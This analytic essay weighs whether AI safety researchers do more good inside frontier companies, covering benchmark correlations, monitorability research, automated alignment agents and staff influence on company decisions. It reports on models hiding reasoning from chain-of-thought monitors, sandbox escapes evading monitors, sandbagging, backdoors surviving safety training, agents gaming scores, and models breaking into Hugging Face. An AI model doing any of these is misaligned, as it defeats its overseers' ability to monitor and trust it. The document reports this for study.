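Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table are hardly distinguishable from tests of capability. The same was true of about half of all the safety benchmarks examined. The scoring formula can matter as much as the subject being tested. For calibration, meaning whether a model is as confident as it should be, one common measure also rewards a model for getting more answers right, and it had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy. Another measure had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

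Ren and colleagues show that stronger models often score better on safety benchmarks. Critics of safety staff make the reverse claim, that safety work makes models stronger, which correlations between models can't establish. Still, a team that spends a year raising its model's TruthfulQA score may only reach a score that the next, larger model would have reached anyway. Ren and colleagues also complain that people treat almost anything from a safety team as safety research, and that companies and grant applicants have reasons to encourage this.

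The study is least fair to research on how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Researchers in that field use QuALITY because its questions are hard. They test whether a person or a weaker model can reach the right answer with a stronger model's help, which the stronger model's own score doesn't measure.

Later studies have focused on how models behave, and mostly find little connection between safe behavior and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between how highly users rate a model and how safely it acts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the least safe. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests models on human rights, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a capability score 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but a score for avoiding harm 0.09 points lower.

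*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about all such numbers. In its first group of about 20 models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety, but enlarging the group to 40 weakened this to −0.16. The paper also found that equally capable models differed in safety depending on which company developed them. That is what one would expect if safety staff can make a model safer without making it more capable, though other differences between the companies could also explain it.

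Canale cites research in which human feedback made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters worse at other tasks, but made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better at them. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) describes a similar reversal without any safety training. In a family of eight small models, those that reasoned better were less truthful (a correlation of −0.989), while among large models reasoning and truthfulness improved together. If this pattern holds at the size of today's best models, a safety researcher at a frontier company is more likely to add to capability than one who experiments on small models elsewhere.

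### Whether anyone can separate the two

Many researchers think it is a mistake to sort projects into safety and capability. In 80,000 Hours' survey, one adviser said that aligning a language model makes it more useful but hardly improves its understanding of the world, which researchers generally see as a main source of the danger. A useful, obedient model could also reduce risk by helping with alignment research or competing with AI systems that have harmful aims. Christiano said that refusing to make AI do what people want, in order to slow AI progress, is like opposing a simpler tax code so that the public will hate taxes more.

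This defence works best against the fear that AI systems will pursue aims of their own. It is much weaker against misuse, because a model that follows instructions may also follow a terrorist's. The results on biological weapons in *Safetywashing* suggest that more capable models have more dangerous knowledge. Another adviser thought that even a safety gain that adds nothing to capability can be harmful if it hides signs of a worse problem or leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

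The boundary is certainly blurred, but that doesn't make every project equally risky. Canale suggests measuring how much effort it takes to keep a given risk below a fixed level as models grow:

effort = *a* × *N*^α

*N* is now any measure of a model's capability, such as its size, and *a* and α vary by risk. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. In a reanalysis of experiments on small text classifiers, Canale found an α of 0.60 for defending them against attacks. At that rate, defending a model ten times larger would take only about four times as much computing power. The results were less encouraging for a planted backdoor, which is a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave when it sees a certain trigger. When the trainers didn't know the trigger, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes tested.

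A safety researcher who wants to avoid speeding up AI should prefer problems that don't shrink as models grow and that customers won't pay to solve, such as finding out whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Teaching models to follow instructions is a poor choice because companies have every reason to do it anyway. A safety-motivated person who does it first speeds up AI a little and doesn't add much safety unless researchers make good use of the extra time.

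## Safety research inside a company and the alternatives outside

Researchers studying whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims would like to see how the pretence develops. This requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages of training, and frontier companies rarely share them with outsiders.

### What a researcher gains inside

80,000 Hours expects an insider to have stronger models, more computing power, better equipment for experiments, more information and stronger collaborators. She can study a new model before its release. If she can also see the training data and checkpoints, she may be able to change one thing, rerun part of the training and see whether the model behaves differently. An outsider with only the finished model can describe its behaviour but often has to guess at the cause. Outsiders can run such experiments on models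 that anyone can download, but these are usually weaker.

A safety researcher's biggest advantage inside a company may be her colleagues. If her method works, she can take it to the people who will train the next model, while an outsider has to publish it and hope they read it.

Access to computing power is less certain, as OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly found. Buck Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. He imagined ten safety-minded people among about 1,000 researchers at a careless company and guessed that they would get 3 per cent of the company's computing power. A critic with experience at Google thought 0.3 per cent was more likely, but that it would still be enough for useful work. If the company spent $10 billion a year on computing, 0.3 per cent would be $30 million, or $3 million for each of the ten,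 which few universities could match.

### Two studies of models' written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can have a second AI system read this text and flag any harmful plans. This safeguard fails if a model can do the harmful reasoning without writing it down, or can keep it out of what it writes. OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) both studied these abilities in late 2026 and reached pessimistic conclusions.

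*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, examines how the way a company builds a model affects its ability to reason without writing and its ability to control what it writes. Models that predicted text better after pretraining, as measured by lower perplexity (*e*^loss), were better at reasoning without writing. Some design changes also improved this ability, while later training by reward and the use of data generated by other models could make models better at controlling what they wrote. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for how easily a monitor can catch a model, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

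Eight months earlier, OpenAI had reported the more hopeful finding that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and that more training after pretraining made them worse at it. The later study shows that some of that training can have the opposite effect. For the strongest models, only someone with access to several stages of training can work out which effect is stronger.

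Another OpenAI project shows how checkpoints can prevent a mistake. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a monitor can spot a model that gives wrong answers on purpose. The researchers ran it repeatedly while a frontier model was training, and late in the run the monitor seemed to get worse. By then the model had mostly stopped giving wrong answers on purpose, so the score depended on chance. Someone with only the finished model would have seen the low score without the earlier ones that helped explain it.

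AISI compared finished or nearly finished models with older ones. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

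AISI also had models try to break out of a sandbox, a simulated closed environment, while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, and Claude refused in 64 per cent of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16 per cent of all its runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

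AISI could not have done OpenAI's study on a frontier model, because it doesn't train any and can't experiment with a company's training. It could have tried a smaller version on downloadable models. OpenAI could have run AISI's tests on its own models and on its rivals' public ones. But AISI had a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards switched off, which Anthropic has little reason to give a competitor. AISI also tested a model under a code name without disclosing whose it was. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

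Researchers inside a company have a large advantage in finding out why models become harder to monitor. A government institute may be a better place to measure whether models are becoming harder to monitor, because several companies will trust it with their models and readers needn't suspect it of protecting a product. The institute can do this work only as long as the companies continue to cooperate.

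### Whether the results leave the company

Safety research that stays inside OpenAI can protect only OpenAI's models, but most of the company's work on monitoring is public. Its researchers introduced their monitoring tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which they presented at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the test data, leaving out tests that relied on private or restricted data, and said they hoped other companies would report their models' results too. OpenAI promised to report results for its own future reasoning models for as long as it relies on monitoring them.

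Outsiders have already built on this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) draws on perplexity figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that better prediction consistently improves a model's ability to reason without writing out the steps. draganover asks all frontier companies to publish how the two are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done. The request suggests that some other companies have not.

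Some research of this kind doesn't need a frontier model. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries more information about its answer. With two colleagues, they tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned in training to fool a monitor. All three became easier to monitor. But only a frontier company can find out whether the method works on its best model, and its managers would then have to agree to add a stage of training.

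An outside body has to persuade companies. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help companies develop common standards and says that AISI isn't seeking to impose requirements. An insider can at least argue for a method before the company settles its training plan. But publication is easier to verify than adoption, and these studies are much better evidence that insiders share their findings than that competitors use them.

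### Safety research by AI agents

Much safety research consists of thinking of a training method, trying it and checking whether the model behaves better. AI agents can now do this too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten common failures, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken opinion.

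Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small downloadable model for about half an hour on one chip, and received its scores on three to five safety tests. It never saw the questions. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

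They took the geometric mean of the shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 per cent. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, including on a test they didn't know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

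The comparison favoured the agents. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed 20 per cent on average. But it also reports that the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

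The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a human researcher cost $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips they used for training, while one person would cost $1,200 for eight hours. The agents also did not seem to need human direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the results were similar.

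In an earlier experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The agents scored 0.97, where 1 means that the strong model does as well as one trained on correct answers. Anthropic puts the cost of the agents' 800 hours of work at about $18,000.

Both experiments used problems with a clear score. Even on these, Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier result. Many of the hardest questions in alignment have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents working on those questions could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying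 to deceive anyone. The company would then train its next model wrongly believing that it knew how to make the model safe.

A safety researcher whose main skill is trying known methods on known tests has therefore become much easier to replace, whether they work inside a company or outside one. A researcher who can find a hidden error in an AI agent's argument, or define a failure that nobody has yet measured, has probably become more valuable.

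Automation doesn't remove the advantage of working inside a company, and may increase it. Anthropic has published the system that ran the agents, so others can use it on their own models. But outsiders would have needed Anthropic's help to run one of Chen and colleagues' tests, in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

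### What outside employers lose

The company's models and chips come with the job, so whoever fills the post can use them. Suppose that access makes every researcher *k* times as productive. Outside, you would produce *a* and the company's second choice would produce *b*. If the second choice would do safety research outside whenever you took the job, the formula for the effect of taking one post simplifies to

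(*k* − 1)(*a* − *b*)

If access doubles output, the second choice is 90 per cent as good as you, and *a* is 1, your impact from joining is only 0.1. With the same figures, it is 1 if the company would otherwise leave the post empty, and −0.8 if the second choice would leave safety research after being turned down. In that last case, your outside employer loses you, and the company gains little by hiring you instead of the second choice.

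So it matters a great deal whether companies and outside groups have posts they can't fill, but nobody seems to publish a count of them. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them, which suggests that another good researcher at Anthropic would add to the work instead of displacing somebody. But outside groups are looking for people too. The announcement of AISI's report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) opened with an appeal for research scientists and engineers to apply.

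Outside employers are at a disadvantage in hiring these people because AI companies pay more. When Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, readers of his essay tried to estimate how much such a move raises pay. One put Anthropic's usual offer to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. Open Philanthropy's nonprofit arm paid its fifth-highest earner about $184,000 in 2023, a third as much. Some Open Philanthropy staff may have earned more, since it also employed people through a company that doesn't disclose salaries, but a university or government institute would find it difficult to close a gap even close to that size.

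Safety researchers move between companies and outside groups in both directions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called models' written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. At the time, Tomek Korbak was at AISI and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Both later worked at OpenAI. Joe Benton, a co-author, moved from Anthropic to METR.

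After moving from AISI to OpenAI, Korbak worked on the November study of what makes models harder to monitor, which AISI couldn't have carried out. AISI finished its own study without Korbak, though the move may have made its work on the subject slower or worse. An independent evaluator also loses someone who can criticise a company without being on its payroll, and the company's computing power doesn't make up for that.

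### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith's job would be to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought this work suited his background in philosophy and would matter more as models became more capable than people. After years of writing about alignment from a distance, he also wanted to see how well his ideas worked in practice.

Carlsmith raised an objection to the job itself, which is that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions do little about that. The difficulty is in building a model that complies with an instruction like "Do not take over the world", which is easy to write. He gave this argument some weight but thought the work was still worth trying.

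He then considered whether anyone who fears a catastrophe should work at Anthropic. He thought the company probably does more good than harm, because it can do things that outsiders can't, such as producing credible evidence of danger from its own models, and is more likely than its competitors to do them. He was less sure of this than he would have liked, but he didn't think the decision depended on it, since he knew people who seemed to be doing good at organisations he trusted less.

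Some people who want governments to restrain AI development say it is better to work for this outside the companies, because the companies have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith supports restraint, but replied that the time it gains is useful only if somebody learns how to make AI safe. He added that a company can help bring about restraint by supporting regulation or setting an example.

Even so, he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He also believed that no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

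Carlsmith's answer is weakest on the complaint that Anthropic already absorbs too much of the field's talent. When many safety researchers share an employer, they may come to think alike, hesitate to criticise it, and treat a job there as the mark of success. The field also suffers more if that one company goes wrong. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real problem and that he was adding to it, but replied that his job was notably better at Anthropic than elsewhere and that having many like-minded colleagues has benefits too. The first point may well justify his own move, but it doesn't apply to a researcher whose project would go nearly as well at a nonprofit.

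He also declined to explain how he compared the job with his other options, although he said much of his uncertainty was about that comparison. His essay therefore addresses the general objections carefully but leaves out the opportunity cost, which may matter most to the decision.

Shlegeris thinks that one more safety person adds much less at Anthropic than at a company with few safety staff, because many people at Anthropic will try to implement reasonable safety methods anyway, while at a careless company nobody else may. If a safety team's achievements grew with the square root of its size, the fourth member would add 0.27 units and the 101st would add 0.05, about a fifth as much. xAI has two or three safety staff, so a newcomer there would be the third or fourth.

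The square root depends on a tiny team being able to get things done, which some of Shlegeris's critics doubt. They say that almost every useful safety measure makes somebody else's work harder, so a few people without powerful allies will struggle to introduce any. Shlegeris accepts that a small team's measures would have to require few resources and be easy to comply with. His advice therefore suits a persistent person with a talent for office politics better than a brilliant researcher who wants to be left alone. He also accepts that Anthropic may be the right place for research that other companies can copy, because the value of that research doesn't depend on how many people at Anthropic would have used it.

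### Career capital and donations

A job at a frontier company can also make a person's later work more valuable. 80,000 Hours considers these companies among the best places to learn about AI and meet the people who will shape it. But it warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of hiring someone from a company, especially someone who still owns its shares. METR's hiring of Benton shows that evaluators don't always object. 80,000 Hours also points out that outside groups now offer good training and contacts.

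The benefits of career capital take time to add up. Suppose an engineer spends two years in a job that does nothing for safety, and this makes her 20 per cent more effective afterwards. She then needs ten years of safety work to make up for the two she lost. If she has only five years before powerful AI arrives, she will do 3.6 years' worth of safety work instead of five. Career capital is a much better argument for taking a safety job at a company, where she can be useful while she learns.

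Employees can also donate part of their pay, much of which comes as shares. According to an Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's essay, the company gives three dollars for every dollar that earlier employees donate, on up to half of their shares, and matches later employees' donations one for one, on up to a quarter. A later employee with $1 million in shares could direct $500,000 to charity by donating $250,000, enough to pay a $184,000 salary for 2.7 years.

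Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now, partly so that he could donate, though he knew they gave him an interest in the company's success. Another employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity. A promise to donate some day is worth much less, and even people who keep it may give too late. In late 2025, one critic complained that nobody seemed to have done anything interesting with the proceeds of an earlier share sale. An employee replied that colleagues had made large plans, still mostly confidential, and that many had used the money to buy more shares so that they could give more later. Waiting makes sense if the shares keep rising and the recipients can wait, but someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years should want the money spent now.

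If a safety-motivated employee had turned down the job, the person hired instead would have received shares too, so only the difference between their donations counts. She will probably give more to AI safety than someone who came for the salary, but perhaps no more than a runner-up who has the same fears. If outside groups need good researchers more than money, her donation may not make up for the work she would have done there herself.

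## Whether safety staff changed company decisions

A safety researcher may join a frontier company to influence what it does, as well as to do research. Employees can do the work themselves, for example by building a system that monitors the company's AI agents for misbehaviour. They can gather evidence of a danger, or write the policy for how managers should respond to it. They can also object to a decision in a meeting or an open letter, or threaten to leave.

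Some ways of changing a company's decisions need much more power than others. An engineer can often build a monitoring system if her manager tolerates it, but a policy on when to stop training a model needs the chief executive's approval. Threatening to leave rarely works unless many people do it together or the person is very hard to replace. 80,000 Hours suggests that employees can become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a small company, by whistleblowing, organising complaints or resigning over something really harmful. It expects this to make no difference in many cases and warns that it could backfire.

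### Ten worried people at a careless company

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a hypothetical careless AI company whose leaders sometimes talk about the risks of AGI but don't take seriously the danger that a model will work against them. Ten safety-minded employees there have little political capital and no support from their bosses, but the company, like many start-ups, lets people work on what they take the initiative to do. The ten have to make sure that leaving them alone is easier than firing them.

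Shlegeris thinks ten very thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from an AI company, even if the company dropped any measure that slowed down another team. The ten would have help from the many more worried people working elsewhere, who could design measures for them to install.

Critics who work at AI companies doubted that many useful measures would pass that test. The one with experience at Google said that even finding out what another team is doing means bothering someone on it. Another commenter added that engineers who have just got a system working want a good reason to risk breaking it. The critic from Google made a partial exception for checking records of AI agents' work afterwards, which would inconvenience few people, particularly if the company also found the results useful.

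Shlegeris estimated that the ten safety staff would get 3 per cent of the company's computing power, and the critic estimated 0.3 per cent. Both started from the ten's 1 per cent share of the researchers. Shlegeris went higher because some of their projects, such as monitoring how staff use the company's own models, are easy to justify on other grounds. The critic went lower because the ten would need less computing power than a capability team and a careless company would value their work less.

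Another commenter compared Shlegeris's 3 per cent with OpenAI's promise to give its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, over four years. If a company had 1, 3, 9 and 27 units of computing power in successive years, 3 per cent of the 40-unit total would be 1.2 units. A fifth of the first year's amount, provided each year for four years, would be only 0.8 units. On these figures, the careless company Shlegeris imagined would give ten people a larger share than OpenAI had publicly promised its best-known safety team.

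The 3 per cent figure is almost certainly too high, but the objection about other people's work is more serious. A safety team that can't disrupt other teams' work can study and monitor the company's models, but it can't delay a release or take a dangerous tool away from another team.

The company could also make things harder for the ten over time. Commenters suggested that it might stop teams from sharing information, or come to see people who worry about misalignment as troublemakers and avoid hiring them. Once AI systems could do most of the work, it might move its most important project to a small, trusted group.

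A former OpenAI employee raised a different problem: safety staff often don't know what to ask for. The commenter thought many of the policies safety staff had pushed for, including the commenter's own, were mostly for show, or useful mainly for showing that a company cared enough to make sacrifices. The commenter saw better security as one of the few exceptions. If so, some of the requests companies refused would not have made anyone much safer.

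### Which cases become public

A group like Shlegeris's ten would probably stay out of the news whether it succeeded or failed. An engineer who persuades her team to run one more test before a release has little reason to tell a reporter. An engineer whose manager ignores her also has little reason to, unless she is angry enough to risk her job.

Nobody can work out from the published cases how often safety staff change company decisions, because successes and refusals may not be reported at the same rate. Suppose that staff ask for 100 changes in a year and get 20. If reporters hear about ten of the successes and two of the 80 refusals, staff will seem to get their way five times out of six, when the true rate is one in five. Reporting could also be skewed toward refusals, which would make staff seem less successful than they are. The cases are better evidence of what kinds of decision staff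 can affect and how long the effect lasts.

Accounts of why a company made a particular decision are also hard to trust. Employees like to think they mattered, and a company would usually rather say it acted on principle than admit it gave in. Internal messages from before the decision are better evidence than either side's later account, but few become public.

### The spread and revision of safety frameworks

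Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the protections each level would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. The company also promised to appoint an officer responsible for the policy.

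Safety-motivated people were running Anthropic, so its policy is poor evidence that employees can persuade reluctant executives. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have imitated it within about a year. The order of events is only weak evidence of this, because all three companies were building similar models and facing similar questions from governments, and the other two might have written such policies anyway. Still, an employee who wants her company to accept a burdensome rule is in a stronger position if a competitor has already accepted it.

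GovAI also describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This may be the frameworks' most lasting effect, because Anthropic can't revise a law the way it can revise its own policy.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic now promised to publish plans for improving safety, and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) described the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. By 8 July, it had issued four more versions, according to the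 changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for dropping them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky has spent years trying to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. If his arguments affected the decision, then a safety-motivated employee changed a major company decision in a way that weakened the policy.

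He may be right that one company's pause achieves little while its competitors carry on, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026, it also had far more to lose by keeping that promise. Anyone who joins a company partly because of its safety framework should therefore expect the company to reconsider the most expensive parts when it would have to act on them, and some safety-minded colleagues to support that.

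### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Safety-motivated people at OpenAI briefly had formal power as well as influence. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, was also a director, and in November 2023 he led the board's push to dismiss Altman for not being "consistently candid" (Fortune, 2024). The board used its legal power to dismiss Altman.

The staff reversed the decision within days. According to Fortune (2025), 770 of them threatened to quit. The threat was believable because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave, so employees could go together and continue their work elsewhere. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of losing the staff had ended the crisis. Sutskever also changed sides and said he deeply regretted what he had done.

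Employees probably had more than one motive. Many trusted Altman more than they trusted a board that had explained very little. OpenAI was also arranging for staff to sell some of their shares, which would be worth much less if the company collapsed. Altman later called the event "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included".

If ten safety researchers had refused to sign with the other 760 employees, the board would still have lost. But if several hundred employees had shared the board's worries, Altman's supporters could not have threatened that nearly everyone would leave. Ordinary staff decided the outcome, which is probably the best argument that safety-motivated people should take ordinary jobs at these companies as well as safety jobs.

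Having safety-motivated people join a company to prepare for a crisis would have a large drawback, because they would speed up its work in the meantime. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, adding 300 ordinary researchers to a company of 1,000 speeds it up by 14 per cent, or 51 days a year. The speedup is smaller if they take jobs that other people would have filled, but it continues every year, and the crisis may never come. Over those years, the influence of their colleagues and the shares they own could also change which side they would take.

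### The promise to the superalignment team

Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how people could safely control AI systems more capable than themselves. Few safety staff have been in a better position to get what they needed. Sutskever was a co-founder and chief scientist, and OpenAI had publicly promised the team computing power, which should have made it embarrassing to withhold.

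OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly didn't get the computing power the company had promised it. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team, less than a year after making the promise.

One explanation is that OpenAI's leaders never cared much about the research. Another is that ChatGPT's success had made chips far more valuable for other purposes than anyone expected when the company made the promise. Sutskever had also just tried to remove the chief executive, which probably made it harder for his team to get resources. All three explanations could be true, and none depends much on the quality of the research.

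The promise was also weak because it offered a fifth of the computing power secured by one date, over four years, without specifying how much the team should get in any particular month. OpenAI could have given the team very little in the first year and still intended, or claimed to intend, to make up the rest later. An applicant for a senior safety job would do better to ask for a definite monthly allocation and the name of the person who can take it away. If the company broke that promise, the applicant would find out within a month.

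### Objections to OpenAI's political activities

The best-documented case of staff pressure concerns political donations rather than research. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), began in 2025 and has campaigned against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna promised it $50 million, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. They had given half by June 2026.

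At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees questioned OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, and pressed the company to clarify its relationship with the group. One of them described the meeting to the news site Transformer, which published the account in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). In it, the company said that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group spoke for it. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement, and his colleague Shantanu Jain was pleased that employees could now show it to congressional staff.

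The timing makes it likely that employees got OpenAI to publish the statement, or at least to publish it sooner. But they may have gained less than they thought. Transformer reported that Lehane had advised on setting up the group, and that the head of an affiliated organisation had privately named OpenAI as one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that OpenAI gave any money. The statement didn't commit Brockman to anything.

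Employees also objected to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, the company dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Curi reported that OpenAI later backed a California bill on independent audits at the last moment, and that researchers at the company said they had helped move it away from resisting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company welcomed internal debate but based its positions mainly on what it was seeing in its own technology.

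At the end of September, Brockman abandoned his plan to give the other $25 million. Lovely (2026) credits the staff in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, which draws on internal Slack messages. Yildirim attributes the decision to an intense backlash, which extended well beyond OpenAI. Curi's sources also thought executives were adapting to public anger and trying to shape regulation they now considered inevitable.

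Both pressures could have contributed, so it makes more sense to ask how much the staff changed the odds. If their objections never made Brockman less likely to withdraw, the probability that he withdrew because of them is

(chance with staff pressure − chance without it) / chance with staff pressure

Suppose that public anger alone gave a 40 per cent chance that he would withdraw, and that staff pressure raised this to 60 per cent. Since he did withdraw, there would be a one-in-three chance that he would have paid without the staff pressure. In expectation, that pressure would have kept 20 per cent of $25 million, or $5 million, from the group. The two percentages are guesses, but even quite a small effect could matter. People who listed OpenAI as their employer had given about $220,000 directly to three candidates, including Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, according to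 Inc. (2026).

A comparison with the group's other main donors gives some further evidence. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million. They faced some of the same public anger as OpenAI, but they don't depend on a staff of AI researchers. Another group that their firm backs opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act, while OpenAI came to support laws like these. This difference is what one would expect if researchers had changed OpenAI's position. However, the firm had long opposed state regulation of AI, and OpenAI could also have had commercial reasons to prefer rules it had helped shape.

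Leading the Future itself endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against Bores, but it kept funding candidates who oppose strict regulation. The super PAC had raised nearly $76 million by the end of June. Guardrails, a political group on the other side that has support from OpenAI employees, had raised about $742,000, or about 1% as much. So although Brockman's reversal cost the super PAC a lot of money, the two sides were still far from evenly matched.

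The researchers' influence over OpenAI may have reduced the company's own influence on policy. One source close to the Trump administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy, although a White House official called it an incredible partner. Whether a less influential OpenAI is good for safety depends on what it would have asked the government to do. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the company clashed with senior officials. This is evidence that the researchers had power, but not that they reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

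These decisions concerned public positions and donations, which executives can change quickly without giving up chips or delaying a product. Researchers who can persuade executives about a super PAC may still fail to persuade them about a training run. OpenAI also showed that its tolerance for dissent was limited when it dismissed three employees that autumn, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information.

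### The Astra delay and the cancelled release

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its new model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI may have been the first company to slow work on one of its own models over such a danger, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also paused some of its model work on 18 August.

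This is the best evidence that writing a company's policy can affect what it later does. Most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when the dangers it covered were largely hypothetical. Three years later, OpenAI cited one of the framework's thresholds to explain a costly delay. If Anthropic's framework inspired OpenAI's, the Anthropic staff who wrote it may have helped delay a competitor's model in the same year that Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause.

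But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. In July, it had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but a similar incident with a stronger model could have been far worse for OpenAI and everyone else. Altman also said that unreleased models were showing various degrees of misalignment.

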